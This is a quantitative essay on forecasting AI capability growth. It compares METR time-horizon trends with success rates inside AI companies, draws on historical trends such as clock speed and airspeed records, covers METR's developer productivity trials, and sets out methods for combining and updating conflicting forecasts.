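| 80% | 4 hours | 22 | 38 |
| 95% | 51 minutes | 31 | 53 |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 40 | 70 |

With a four-month doubling time, AI would reach a time horizon of one working month in spring 2027 at a 50% success rate, around the start of 2028 at 80%, and in the summer of 2029 at 99%. The delay between any two success rates is the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between their horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5, an older model, horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. With that ratio of 5.5, the 80% date would come 10 months after the 50% date instead of 8.

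Since 16 hours is a lower bound for Mythos's 50% horizon, the 50% date could be earlier. A true horizon of 32 hours would move it four months earlier without changing the 80% date. The 80% horizon is therefore a better starting point for forecasting reliable automation, and it is also better measured for the strongest models.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) compared benchmark-based projections with success rates inside two AI companies. It found that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The projections were roughly 6 and 9 hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. The projection in AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, was too high by a factor of more than 100.

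Naam made the projections by converting ECI scores into 80% horizons, assuming that the horizon doubles with every 5 points. METR did not measure these horizons directly. An error in the assumed rate would change the ratios even if the company data were perfect.

Google's figure comes from a chart released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists that model's card as updated on 13 October 2026. The chart covers a single period, so it gives no trend. OpenAI has published more data. Its *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, covers January to July. The November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reports that from March to October agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible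 requests and for faulty tools.

These success rates measure something different from METR's time horizon:

| | METR's time horizon | OpenAI's internal success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed suite | Whatever researchers chose to delegate |
| Human time | Measured for most tasks | Estimated |
| Judge of success | Mostly an automatic scorer | In the September report, an AI classifier, with uncertain outcomes left out |
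| Human help | None | At least one intervention in over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks in the September report; the November figures are for agents working on their own |

If OpenAI's time estimates assume someone who knows the company's code, much of the gap comes from measuring in different units. Naam argues that the discrepancies go well beyond the tenfold difference between specialists and METR's programmers. But the factors multiply, so a tenfold difference would leave only 3.3-fold of the 33-fold gap unexplained, or seven months of progress at a four-month doubling time. If specialists are only three times faster, an 11-fold gap remains, or 14 months. Anyone who wants to know when AI can replace a company's own researchers still has to count the whole gap, because those researchers are specialists.

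The trend in success rates also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose agents succeed on 60% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones. If researchers start with an equal mix and later delegate 70% hard tasks, the overall rate falls from 40% to 32% even though the agents haven't changed. Researchers might also learn to delegate what agents do well, which would raise the rate. OpenAI warned that changes in delegation may explain part of its improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

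### Whether the gap is growing

A forecaster can easily correct for a constant gap by adding a fixed delay to the trendline. If the horizon at work is always one thirty-third of the projected one, it reaches any given length about 5 doublings later, which is 20 months at a four-month doubling time and 35 months at a seven-month one. If the horizon at work doubles only half as fast as the projected one, the delay grows over time. With a four-month doubling time for the projected horizon, five doublings at work take 40 months instead of 20, and ten take 80 instead of 40.

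Naam says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than the projections did. We can roughly check this with the four percentages in OpenAI's November summary. We place each group of tasks at the geometric midpoint of its range, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draw a logistic curve like METR's through each month's two points.

| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
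|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50%, work inside OpenAI seems to have roughly kept pace with the benchmark trend. At 80%, it fell far behind, as Naam says. The October value equals his 16 minutes, but partly by luck, because his figure includes the upward adjustment.

But the 80% result is fragile. All four success rates are below 50%, so the curve has to be extended far beyond them to reach 80%. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, and its doubling time would fall from 19 months to about 6. Naam had more data, because OpenAI sorts tasks into several lengths and reports them month by month. His trend still covers only four months, and the mix of tasks may have shifted during that time, so a widening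 gap at 80% is plausible but not established.

Comparing 50% horizons gives a smaller gap. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week on METR's new suite, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. If the week is a 50% horizon, it is 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated above, or 15 months of progress at that rate. The account is second-hand, and OpenAI's researchers may have used several models in October.

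### Progress in different kinds of work

A single figure for "real work" leaves out differences between tasks that are as large as the difference between benchmark and workplace. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. On the October curve, a drop from 79% to 25% corresponds to tasks nearly 40 times as long, or about five doublings. Some of that difference may arise because monitoring tasks are shorter. For broader categories, TechRadar reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

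Those figures are levels, and a forecaster also needs to know how fast they are changing. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML and cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to verify either. One reason, according to Newsroom America, is that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

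Differences in how fast skills improve matter most for forecasts about whole jobs, since a job needs all of its parts. Suppose AI needs four more doublings in both coding and experiment planning before it can do a researcher's job. If coding ability doubles every 4 months and planning ability every 12, AI will be ready to do the coding in 16 months but the whole job only in four years. Extrapolating from a benchmark made up mostly of coding would give 16 months. Research might still speed up long before AI can do the whole job, because people could keep the planning and delegate the rest.

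There are early signs that AI is starting to contribute to the parts of the work that need judgement. Infobae reports that the staff who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said that his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. These are the impressions of a few employees about their own company's product, and colleagues in later-stage training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

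## Historical trends that ended differently

The number of transistors on a chip has been doubling for half a century, but the clock speed of the same chips stopped doubling in about 2004. A forecaster could cite the first trend as a precedent for AI progress continuing, or the second as a precedent for it stopping. Anyone who argues from precedent first has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to treat as similar to the present one. AI capability belongs to many reference classes, and the data doesn't show which is the right one.

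The choice can decide the forecast. A simple rule, due to Laplace, says that if $s$ of $n$ similar trends continued, the next one will continue with probability

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

Laplace's rule of succession gives a 75% chance that a trend will continue if the reference class is transistor counts and solar power, which both kept growing, and 25% if it is clock speed and airspeed records, which both stalled. A 16-hour AI time horizon that doubles every four months would reach a working month in 14 months. Two forecasters with the same chart could put the chance of that at 75% and 25% because they chose different reference classes.

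### Five trends extended from the past

The table extends five trends from a date when a forecaster might have relied on them. The airspeed projection adds a fixed amount each year, and the others grow or shrink by a fixed percentage.

| Measure | Trend | Projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on one chip | 2,300 in 1971, doubling every two years | 110 billion in 2022 | 80 billion |
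| Processor clock speed | 0.74 MHz in 1971 to 3.8 GHz in 2004 | about 670 GHz in 2024 | about 6 GHz |
| Airspeed record | 2,070 mph in 1965, rising 129 mph a year | about 3,500 mph in 1976 | 2,194 mph |
| World solar capacity | about 1 GW in 2000 to 23 GW in 2009 | about 260 GW in 2016 | about 300 GW |
| Births per woman, South Korea | 1.24 in 2015 to 0.98 in 2018 | 0.66 in 2023 | 0.72 |

Transistor counts are the usual example of a trend that lasted, but their original growth rate didn't. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, saw the number of components on a chip doubling every year and expected this to continue for another decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. A forecast made then at the old rate would have been too high by a factor of 32 by 1985. The slower trend lasted because manufacturers kept finding ways to make transistors smaller and customers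 kept paying for increasingly expensive factories. The known limit, that a transistor can't be smaller than an atom, was too distant to help with a forecast.

Heat ended the rapid rise in clock speed. The power a transistor uses for switching is proportional to $CV^2f$, where $C$ is its capacitance, $V$ the voltage and $f$ the clock speed. Shrinking every dimension by a factor $k$ lets engineers divide $C$ and $V$ by $k$ and multiply $f$ by $k$. Each transistor's power and area then both fall by a factor of $k^2$, so the heat per unit of area stays the same. But transistors leak more current as the voltage falls, and in the early 2000s designers could no longer lower it much. With $V$ fixed, raising the clock speed at the old rate multiplies the heat per unit of area by $k^2$ with each shrink.

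Some engineers foresaw this limit. When Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out the scaling rule in 1974, they noted that leakage would not follow it. In 2001 Intel's Patrick Gelsinger warned that chips were on course to reach the heat density of a nuclear reactor. Intel still planned a 4 GHz Pentium 4 and didn't cancel it until late 2004. A chart of heat per square centimetre would have shown the limit approaching, which the chart of clock speeds did not.

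### Airspeed records

*Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, covers the official records from 1903 to 1976. The record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, broke it in 1956, and then by 129 mph a year until 1965. Over the next eleven years it rose by only about 124 mph in total. An American SR-71 spy plane flew at 3,529.56 km/h (2,194 mph) on 28 July 1976, and that record still stood forty years later, according to *Eldon Joersz* (2016) by FAI, the federation that certifies aviation records.

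The fast trend had lasted nine years by 1965, longer than METR's series has so far. Under Lindy's law, it would have had an even chance of lasting at least another nine years, until 1974.

Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, describes the airspeed record as the product of three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limit and a better one replaced it. He thinks the last generation, ramjets, topped out at about 3,500 km/h, and that nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. The lack of demand is the more convincing explanation. FAI's *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)* lists the SR-71 under turbojets, and the rocket-powered X-15 had already flown at more than 4,500 mph (about 7,200 km/h) in 1967. AI Impacts' series omits that flight because it includes only aircraft that take off under their own power, and a bomber carried the X-15 into the air.

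Engineers could build faster aircraft, but few customers wanted a faster crewed one that could use a runway. This was partly foreseeable. The US government cut its Mach 3 bomber back to a research project in 1961, when missiles could do the same job. When a trend consists of several technologies in succession, a forecaster has to ask who will pay for the next one and whether it will arrive before the current one reaches its limit.

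### Solar power and birth rates

Official forecasters made the opposite mistake with solar power, expecting growth to level off. In 2009 the International Energy Agency projected 244 GW of solar capacity by 2030, and the world passed that in 2016. The agency's main scenario that year assumed governments would adopt no new policies, so it was not quite a forecast. But Alexander shows that each of the agency's later outlooks also projected that yearly installations would flatten, and they kept growing. Subsidies and falling prices sustained the growth. The price trend went back to 1980, so a forecaster in 2009 could have known about it, though not about later policies.

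The United Nations' projections of birth rates have a similar record. In 2019 the UN projected that South Korea would have about 1.1 births per woman in the early 2020s. That was nearly 0.4 too high for 2023, while the trendline in the table was 0.06 too low. The UN's statistical model assumes that very low birth rates drift back towards a long-run level, and it estimates this drift only from countries where a recovery has already begun, which leaves out those still in decline. A birth rate can't fall below zero, but nobody has a theory that predicts where above zero it will stop. Alexander notes that South Korea's may have levelled off last year, while those of Colombia and Chile are still falling.

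In these two cases, the forecasters expected a slowdown without identifying anything that would cause one soon. In the two cases where the trend stalled, the cause was visible in a different data series, heat in one and aircraft orders in the other. Four famous cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest asking anyone who predicts a plateau in AI which series already shows signs of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), which summarizes METR's assessment of Anthropic, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Beyond a year, the obvious series to watch are spending and computing power.

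### What the AI winters interrupted

The two "AI winters", usually dated 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000, are defined by falls in funding and interest. The British government cut funding for AI research after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, and the US military's research agency cut its own funding soon afterwards. In 1987 the market for specialised AI computers collapsed. The critics' warnings had some basis, since researchers had promised far more than their programs could do.

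It is harder to say whether performance also stalled, because few people recorded it. The best series is for chess. AI Impacts examined the top program's rating on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018, which covers the whole second winter. Progress was so steady that Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, singles out a 2008 rating that was only four years ahead of the trend. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, in the middle of that winter.

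Chess programs had an advantage, though, because they ran faster on each new generation of general-purpose computers, which other industries paid for. Expert systems, the commercial programs whose failure helped bring on the second winter, left no comparable record of performance. The winters broke the trend in funding but not the trend in chess performance, and nobody knows whether they broke the trends in most other abilities. This is only mildly reassuring about a future winter, because today's AI trends depend on developers' own spending far more than computer chess did, so a collapse in funding could break them.

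### AI Impacts' survey of sudden jumps

A trend can also fail by jumping far ahead of its line. AI Impacts collected historical examples over several years. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs. They then looked for measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and had data that was easy to find. They expressed the size of each jump in years of earlier progress:

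$$\text{jump} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{past progress per year}} - \text{years since the last value}.$$

The Fairey Delta 2 raised the airspeed record from 822 to 1,132 mph in under seven months. At 16 mph a year, that increase would have taken about 19 years.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, covers 38 trends. It counts 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, including 39 equal to at least a hundred years. Many occurred in trends so noisy or sparse that a surprising point meant little, so a researcher judged whether each jump was a clear departure from an established trend. Fourteen of the 39 larger jumps met that test. They occurred in 12 of the 38 trends (32%) and came from only ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first intercontinental missile and nuclear weapons.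 Explosives had taken roughly a thousand years to go from about half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight, when the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times its power.

The number of years by which a technology beats its trend depends on which curve the researchers extend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and against a curve that reflects this, the ship was 11 or 13 years ahead.

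How the cases were selected matters even more. Suppose 5% of all technology trends contain a large, clear jump, and people nominate half of those but only 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 trends, the survey would receive 25 with a jump and about 48 without. About a third of its cases would then contain a jump, close to AI Impacts' 32%. AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound.

*a prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, avoids choosing technologies for their jumps by starting from 50 in a Wikipedia list compiled for other purposes. Its author judged that 12 of them (24%) had a big jump, and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be 8% of the 50. The author based these judgements mostly on each technology's Wikipedia entry, and admits that an interest in jumps may have inflated the count.

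Grace also noticed that sudden changes in the rate of progress tend to accompany jumps. Fifteen of the trends had such changes, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a jump. If that holds generally, a jump is a sign of faster progress to come, which would count against treating Claude Mythos Preview as a one-off step. But the way jumps are measured creates some of this pattern. If a record that rose by 1 unit a year starts to rise by 10, and the next data point comes two years later, the formula gives a jump of 18 years even though only the slope changed. Grace says the observation needs checking before anyone relies on it.

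The survey's two AI trends, chess and image recognition, contained no jump equal to ten years of progress. This does not rule out large jumps, because in a fast-moving field even a very large jump can amount to less than ten years of progress. If time horizons double every seven months, ten years of progress multiplies them by about 145,000. A model that raised the horizon overnight from 16 hours to 1,600, or nearly ten working months, would be only four years ahead of the trend, too little for AI Impacts to count.

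Some of the jumps had causes that a forecaster could have tracked. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft was about as fast as an ocean liner, but it couldn't cross an ocean. For the next 16 years, aircraft gained speed and range without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the distance without stopping. The first aircraft to do so was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. The same could happen with AI on tests where models still score zero, as with the tasks that Erdil thinks trendlines miss.

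### Which trends get remembered

The record of past trends is itself a selection. People name and chart a trend once it has lasted, so Moore's two-year doubling is famous and his one-year doubling is not. If people record lasting trends with probability $r_L$ and failed ones with probability $r_F$, then

$$\text{odds of lasting, in the record} = \text{true odds} \times \frac{r_L}{r_F}.$$

Suppose half of all trends last twenty years, and people are four times as likely to record those trends as the others. Then 80% of recorded trends will have lasted twenty years.

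Well-known trends that ended, such as airspeed, partly offset this bias, but trends that faded before anyone charted them are still missing. AI Impacts left out many suggested cases because it found no data on them, and Nagy and colleagues' hindcasts of technology costs have the same gap.

A forecaster can avoid the bias by listing every trend that people were following at some past date, such as 1990, and finding out what happened to each one, including the dull ones. Albright's review of forecasts from 1967 comes close to this.

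### What to do when past cases disagree

When two precedents or two studies point in opposite directions, it is tempting to pick the one that seems more similar or to split the difference. It is better to find out first why they differ:

1. Did they measure different things? If so, they may not conflict at all, and the relevant one is the one whose measure matches the forecast.
2. Did conditions change between them? If so, the relevant one is the one whose conditions resemble those of the forecast period.
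3. Could noise explain the difference? If so, they are two estimates of the same quantity, and their average is better than either.

If none of these explains the conflict, the forecaster has to keep both cases and decide how much weight each deserves.

Transistor counts and clock speed measure different things, and conditions changed when designers could no longer lower the voltage. Noise can't explain a gap between 670 GHz and 6 GHz. Studies of AI and programming show how much the choice of measure alone can matter. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports on a study of more than 100,000 developers, in which agents that edit code alongside a person raised lines written by 741%, proposed changes by 65% and software releases by 20%.

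### METR's developer trials

METR's two trials of AI coding tools are a harder case, because they measured the same quantity but their results seem to conflict. In the first, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in large software projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

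*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a second trial, which METR began in August 2025. For ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Noise is the easiest explanation to check. The intervals for the original group and the returning developers overlap, and the later one includes zero, so it might seem that nothing has changed. But the right test is whether the difference between the two results could be zero. On a logarithmic scale, the intervals imply standard errors of about 0.079 and 0.144. If the two errors are independent, the difference in standard errors is

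$$\frac{\ln 1.19 - \ln 0.82}{\sqrt{0.079^2 + 0.144^2}} \approx 2.3.$$

The ratio of time with AI to time without it fell by 31%, with a 95% range from 5% to 50%. Chance alone would produce a drop this large only about 2% of the time, but the difference between the returning and the new developers is only one standard error.

Conditions had changed since the first trial, when developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. During 2025 many developers moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task on their own. They also gained experience with the tools. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* lists large codebases and developers' familiarity with them among the likely causes of the slowdown,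 so AI should have helped the new group more. The new group's result doesn't show this, but it is too noisy to rule it out.

The trials also differ in what they measured, even though they use the same formula. By late 2025 some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. The second trial therefore measured the effect of AI on the tasks developers were still willing to do without it.

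For example, suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long by hand, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer keeps 40% of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving is only 19%.

METR considers the second trial's estimates a likely lower bound for this reason, and only very weak evidence of how much the effect has grown. It does think, partly from talking to developers, that they gain more from AI than they did in early 2025. Those conversations deserve little weight, given how badly developers in the first trial misjudged their own speed. The better argument is that the known selection effects mostly hide a benefit from AI, so they are unlikely to have created the improvement.

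The comparison is imperfect because the 19% slowdown includes six of the original 16 developers who did not return. If AI slowed those six the most, the change among the other ten is smaller than it looks. Comparing the ten with their own earlier results would show whether it is. Times are also less reliable in the second trial because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

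The trials therefore conflict less than they appear to. AI tools and the way developers use them probably improved during 2025, and selection makes the later saving look smaller than it was. A forecaster can use the direction of the change, but a line through the two results would treat a shift in the sample as part of the trend.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids much of the selection. Every participant worked on the same task, making a training script run faster, and the researchers randomly assigned each one Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had an AI model, so nobody had a reason to opt out to avoid working without one. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the pilot only compared two models on one task. It didn't measure how much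 faster people work with either model than without AI, so its result can't extend the series that the earlier trials began.

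## Combining conflicting evidence into a forecast and updating it

The evidence leaves three reasonable ways to extend METR's time horizon. It could double about every 7 months, as it has over the long run, or every 4 months, as it has recently, or more slowly as growth in computing power falls off. A forecaster who can't tell which is right can use all three, weighting each one by the probability that it describes the coming period.

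### A forecast from three models

Suppose the horizon is exactly 16 hours, METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, and we want a forecast for two years later. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the horizon doubles every 14 months in the slowing model. In every model, random shocks with a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings a year accumulate, as in the earlier random-walk example, so the standard deviation after two years is $0.8\sqrt{2}$, or 1.13 doublings. We leave out error in the estimated drift because the disagreement between the models already represents it.

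| Model | Weight | Median after two years | 80% range | Chance of exceeding a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 40% | 172 hours | 63 to 471 hours | 52% |
| Doubles every 4 months | 40% | 1,024 hours | 375 to 2,800 hours | 99% |
| Doubles every 14 months | 20% | 52 hours | 19 to 143 hours | 7% |
| Combined | | 270 hours | 44 to 1,750 hours | 62% |

The top of each model's range is about 7 times the bottom. For the combined forecast it is about 39 times. If model $i$ has weight $w_i$, mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and $\bar m$ is the weighted average of the means, the combined variance is

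$$\sum w_i\sigma_i^2 + \sum w_i(m_i - \bar m)^2.$$

The first term is the average of the models' own variances, here 1.28. The second, 2.76, comes from the disagreement between the models. A forecaster who averages the three models into a single line and gives that line one model's scatter omits the second term. Here, omitting it raises the estimated chance of exceeding a working month from 62% to 74%.

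The disagreement term grows with the square of time, while the variance from shocks grows in proportion to time, and here the two are equal after about 11 months. The weights hardly matter for a forecast of the next few months, but beyond a year or two they matter more than anything else.

The weights in the table are illustrative. Hindcasts can help set them, because a model that predicted held-out scores well should get more weight. The weights should also depend on how far ahead the forecast looks. OpenAI's spending plans give little reason to expect a slowdown in compute before 2028, so 20% may be too much for the slow model over two years, though it would be too little over ten. Changing the weights shows how much the forecast depends on them. Moving 20 points from the fast model to the 7-month model lowers the chance of exceeding a working month to 52%, and moving them the other way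 raises it to 71%.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, uses a weighted mixture in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) to forecast when a company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group gives the most weight to coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI, and also uses time horizons and AI companies' revenue.

In the simplest version of the uplift method, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, estimates that uplift is now 2x, that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that the milestone corresponds to an uplift of 20x. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. But if uplift today is only 1.2x, the same calculation gives 33 months. METR's trials of AI coding tools can't rule out a value that low.

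### Agreement that comes from shared data

The three methods are not independent. Kokotajlo chose the parameters for all of them, they use the same underlying model of compute and software progress, and the revenue method treats revenue as a function of the ECI. Kokotajlo was struck that they gave nearly the same date "independently", and this made him slightly more confident. The authors acknowledge in a footnote that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters.

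To see how much this matters, suppose three measures each favour the faster trend by 3 to 1. If their errors are independent, the odds multiply to 27 to 1. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, then $n$ equally precise measures that agree are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.7$, the three are worth 1.25, and the odds are about 4 to 1.

The ECI includes METR's results among its inputs, so the two are not independent. Even two tests with no tasks in common would share errors if both were run on the same models. If Mythos was an unusually lucky training run, it would score above the trend on both tests, and we would learn little from the second chart about whether the next model will do the same.

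Forecasters also read one another's work, so their forecasts may not be independent. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), drafted mainly by language models and reviewed by people, describes expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models as independent approaches. It argues that a shift towards earlier dates in all of them strengthens the signal, but concedes that the methods share significant limitations. Survey respondents and market traders can both see METR's chart, for example, so an error in it could shift both groups' forecasts.

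### How far one reading should move the odds

Suppose we start with even odds between doubling every 7 months and doubling every 4, and a new score arrives. If the score shows growth of $y$ doublings with standard error $s$, and the slow and fast trends predict $m_S$ and $m_F$, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of the fast trend by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{(y-m_S)^2 - (y-m_F)^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

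METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.64 doublings. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard errors, so $s$ is about 0.93 doublings.

After six months, the slow trend predicts 0.86 doublings and the fast one predicts 1.5. If the score matches the fast trend exactly, the odds in favor of that trend rise by a factor of $\exp(0.64^2/(2 \times 0.93^2))$, or 1.27, which raises its probability from 50% to 56%.

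The actual jump to Opus 4.6 was more dramatic but would have moved the odds even less. Going from 320 minutes to 12 hours in 73 days is 1.17 doublings, well above either prediction. But the two predictions for that period differ by only a quarter of a doubling, so even if we treat the earlier score as exact, the probability of the fast trend rises only to 55%.

To reach odds of 20 to 1 from a single score that matches the fast trend, the predictions have to be 2.27 doublings apart, which takes about 21 months. If the starting score is equally uncertain and its error is independent, it takes 30. Both figures assume that progress follows one of the trends exactly. With random shocks of 0.8 doublings a year and a known starting point, the wait is much longer:

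| Standard error of the new score | Months to 20 to 1, no shocks | Months to 20 to 1, with shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 doublings (a factor of 3.5 either way) | 21 | 39 |
| 0.3 doublings (a factor of 1.5 either way) | 7 | 29 |
| None | first score | 28 |

Shocks therefore limit how much better measurement helps us estimate the slope. With a standard error of 0.3 doublings, the six-month score would raise the probability to 91% if there were no shocks, but to only 62% with them, because we can't tell from a precise score whether the latest model was a lucky one.

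Precise scores would still improve the forecast, because an error in the starting level carries over in full to every later date. They would also let us check old forecasts, which is often impossible when the result could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Several forecasters published numbers for METR's benchmark before the results were in. Ajeya Cotra of METR made her forecast on 14 January 2026 and reviewed it that March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the predicted horizon from a central trajectory of the AI 2027 timelines model.

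The best available evidence of the outcome is Faisal's second-hand account of METR's November results, which gives GPT-6 Astra a time horizon of a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, METR's usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons gives an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Success rate | Forecast | Long-run trend at the time | Reported or implied by November |
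|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January | 50% | 24 hours | just under 20 hours | about 40 hours |
| Cotra, March | 50% | over 100 hours | about 32 hours | about 40 hours |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May | 80% | 3.4 hours | 3.4 hours | 7 to 10 hours |
| AI 2027 trajectory, April 2025 | 80% | about 120 hours | 1.4 to 2.1 hours | 7 to 10 hours |

The trend values take the latest score available at the time and double it every 7 months, except for Cotra's January value, which is her own. For AI 2027, the trend starts from an 80% horizon inferred from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 56 minutes. The November figures come from a new task suite. GPT-6.2 Astra, released that month, may score higher.

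On these figures, the long-run trend was too low every time, and the forecasts furthest from it, Cotra's in March and the AI 2027 trajectory, were too high.

### Errors of slope and starting point

The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours is almost exactly what a 7-month doubling time gives from the survey's 1.5-hour baseline. That baseline went out of date on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, when METR added Mythos with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes (Naam gives 4 hours). From there, the same doubling time would have given 6.7 hours by the end of the year. Much of the error therefore came from the starting point, and a forecaster could have reduced it by asking how much better the unlisted models already were.

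The same thing happened with revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which 421 people forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them a baseline of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's figure from August 2024. The true combined figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion.

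The median forecast implies 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $22 billion from the correct baseline. On a logarithmic scale, then, roughly half the error came from the baseline and half from faster growth than expected. Epoch AI thinks some respondents may also have confused annualised revenue with total revenue for the year, but it doubts that this explains much of the error.

Ryan Greenblatt's forecast after GPT-5 more clearly had the wrong slope. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he estimated doubling times of 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He thought the last figure could reflect a one-time jump with o3, and expected about 170 days over the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes, a 170-day doubling time gives about 18 hours by the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, less than half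 the reported working week. A one-time jump was a reasonable explanation, because it fitted the data at the time about as well as a new trend did.

### Errors in the width of the range

In January, Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. If her uncertainty was roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, she gave about a 1% chance to a horizon above 100 hours, which was her best guess seven weeks later.

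A change that large suggests the first range was too narrow. The 12-hour score for Opus 4.6 doesn't explain it by itself, because ten more months at a 4-month doubling time would take 12 hours to 68, and reaching 100 would require doublings every 3.3 months. Cotra said she didn't take the 12 hours literally. She relied more on the model having solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks estimated at over 8 hours, and on examples of agents building a web browser and a C compiler.

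If the November figure is right, the result was at the 80th percentile of her January range, which is reasonable, and the March guess was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. But one result isn't enough to judge the width of a range. We would need dozens of resolved questions to see whether 60% ranges contain the answer 60% of the time, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

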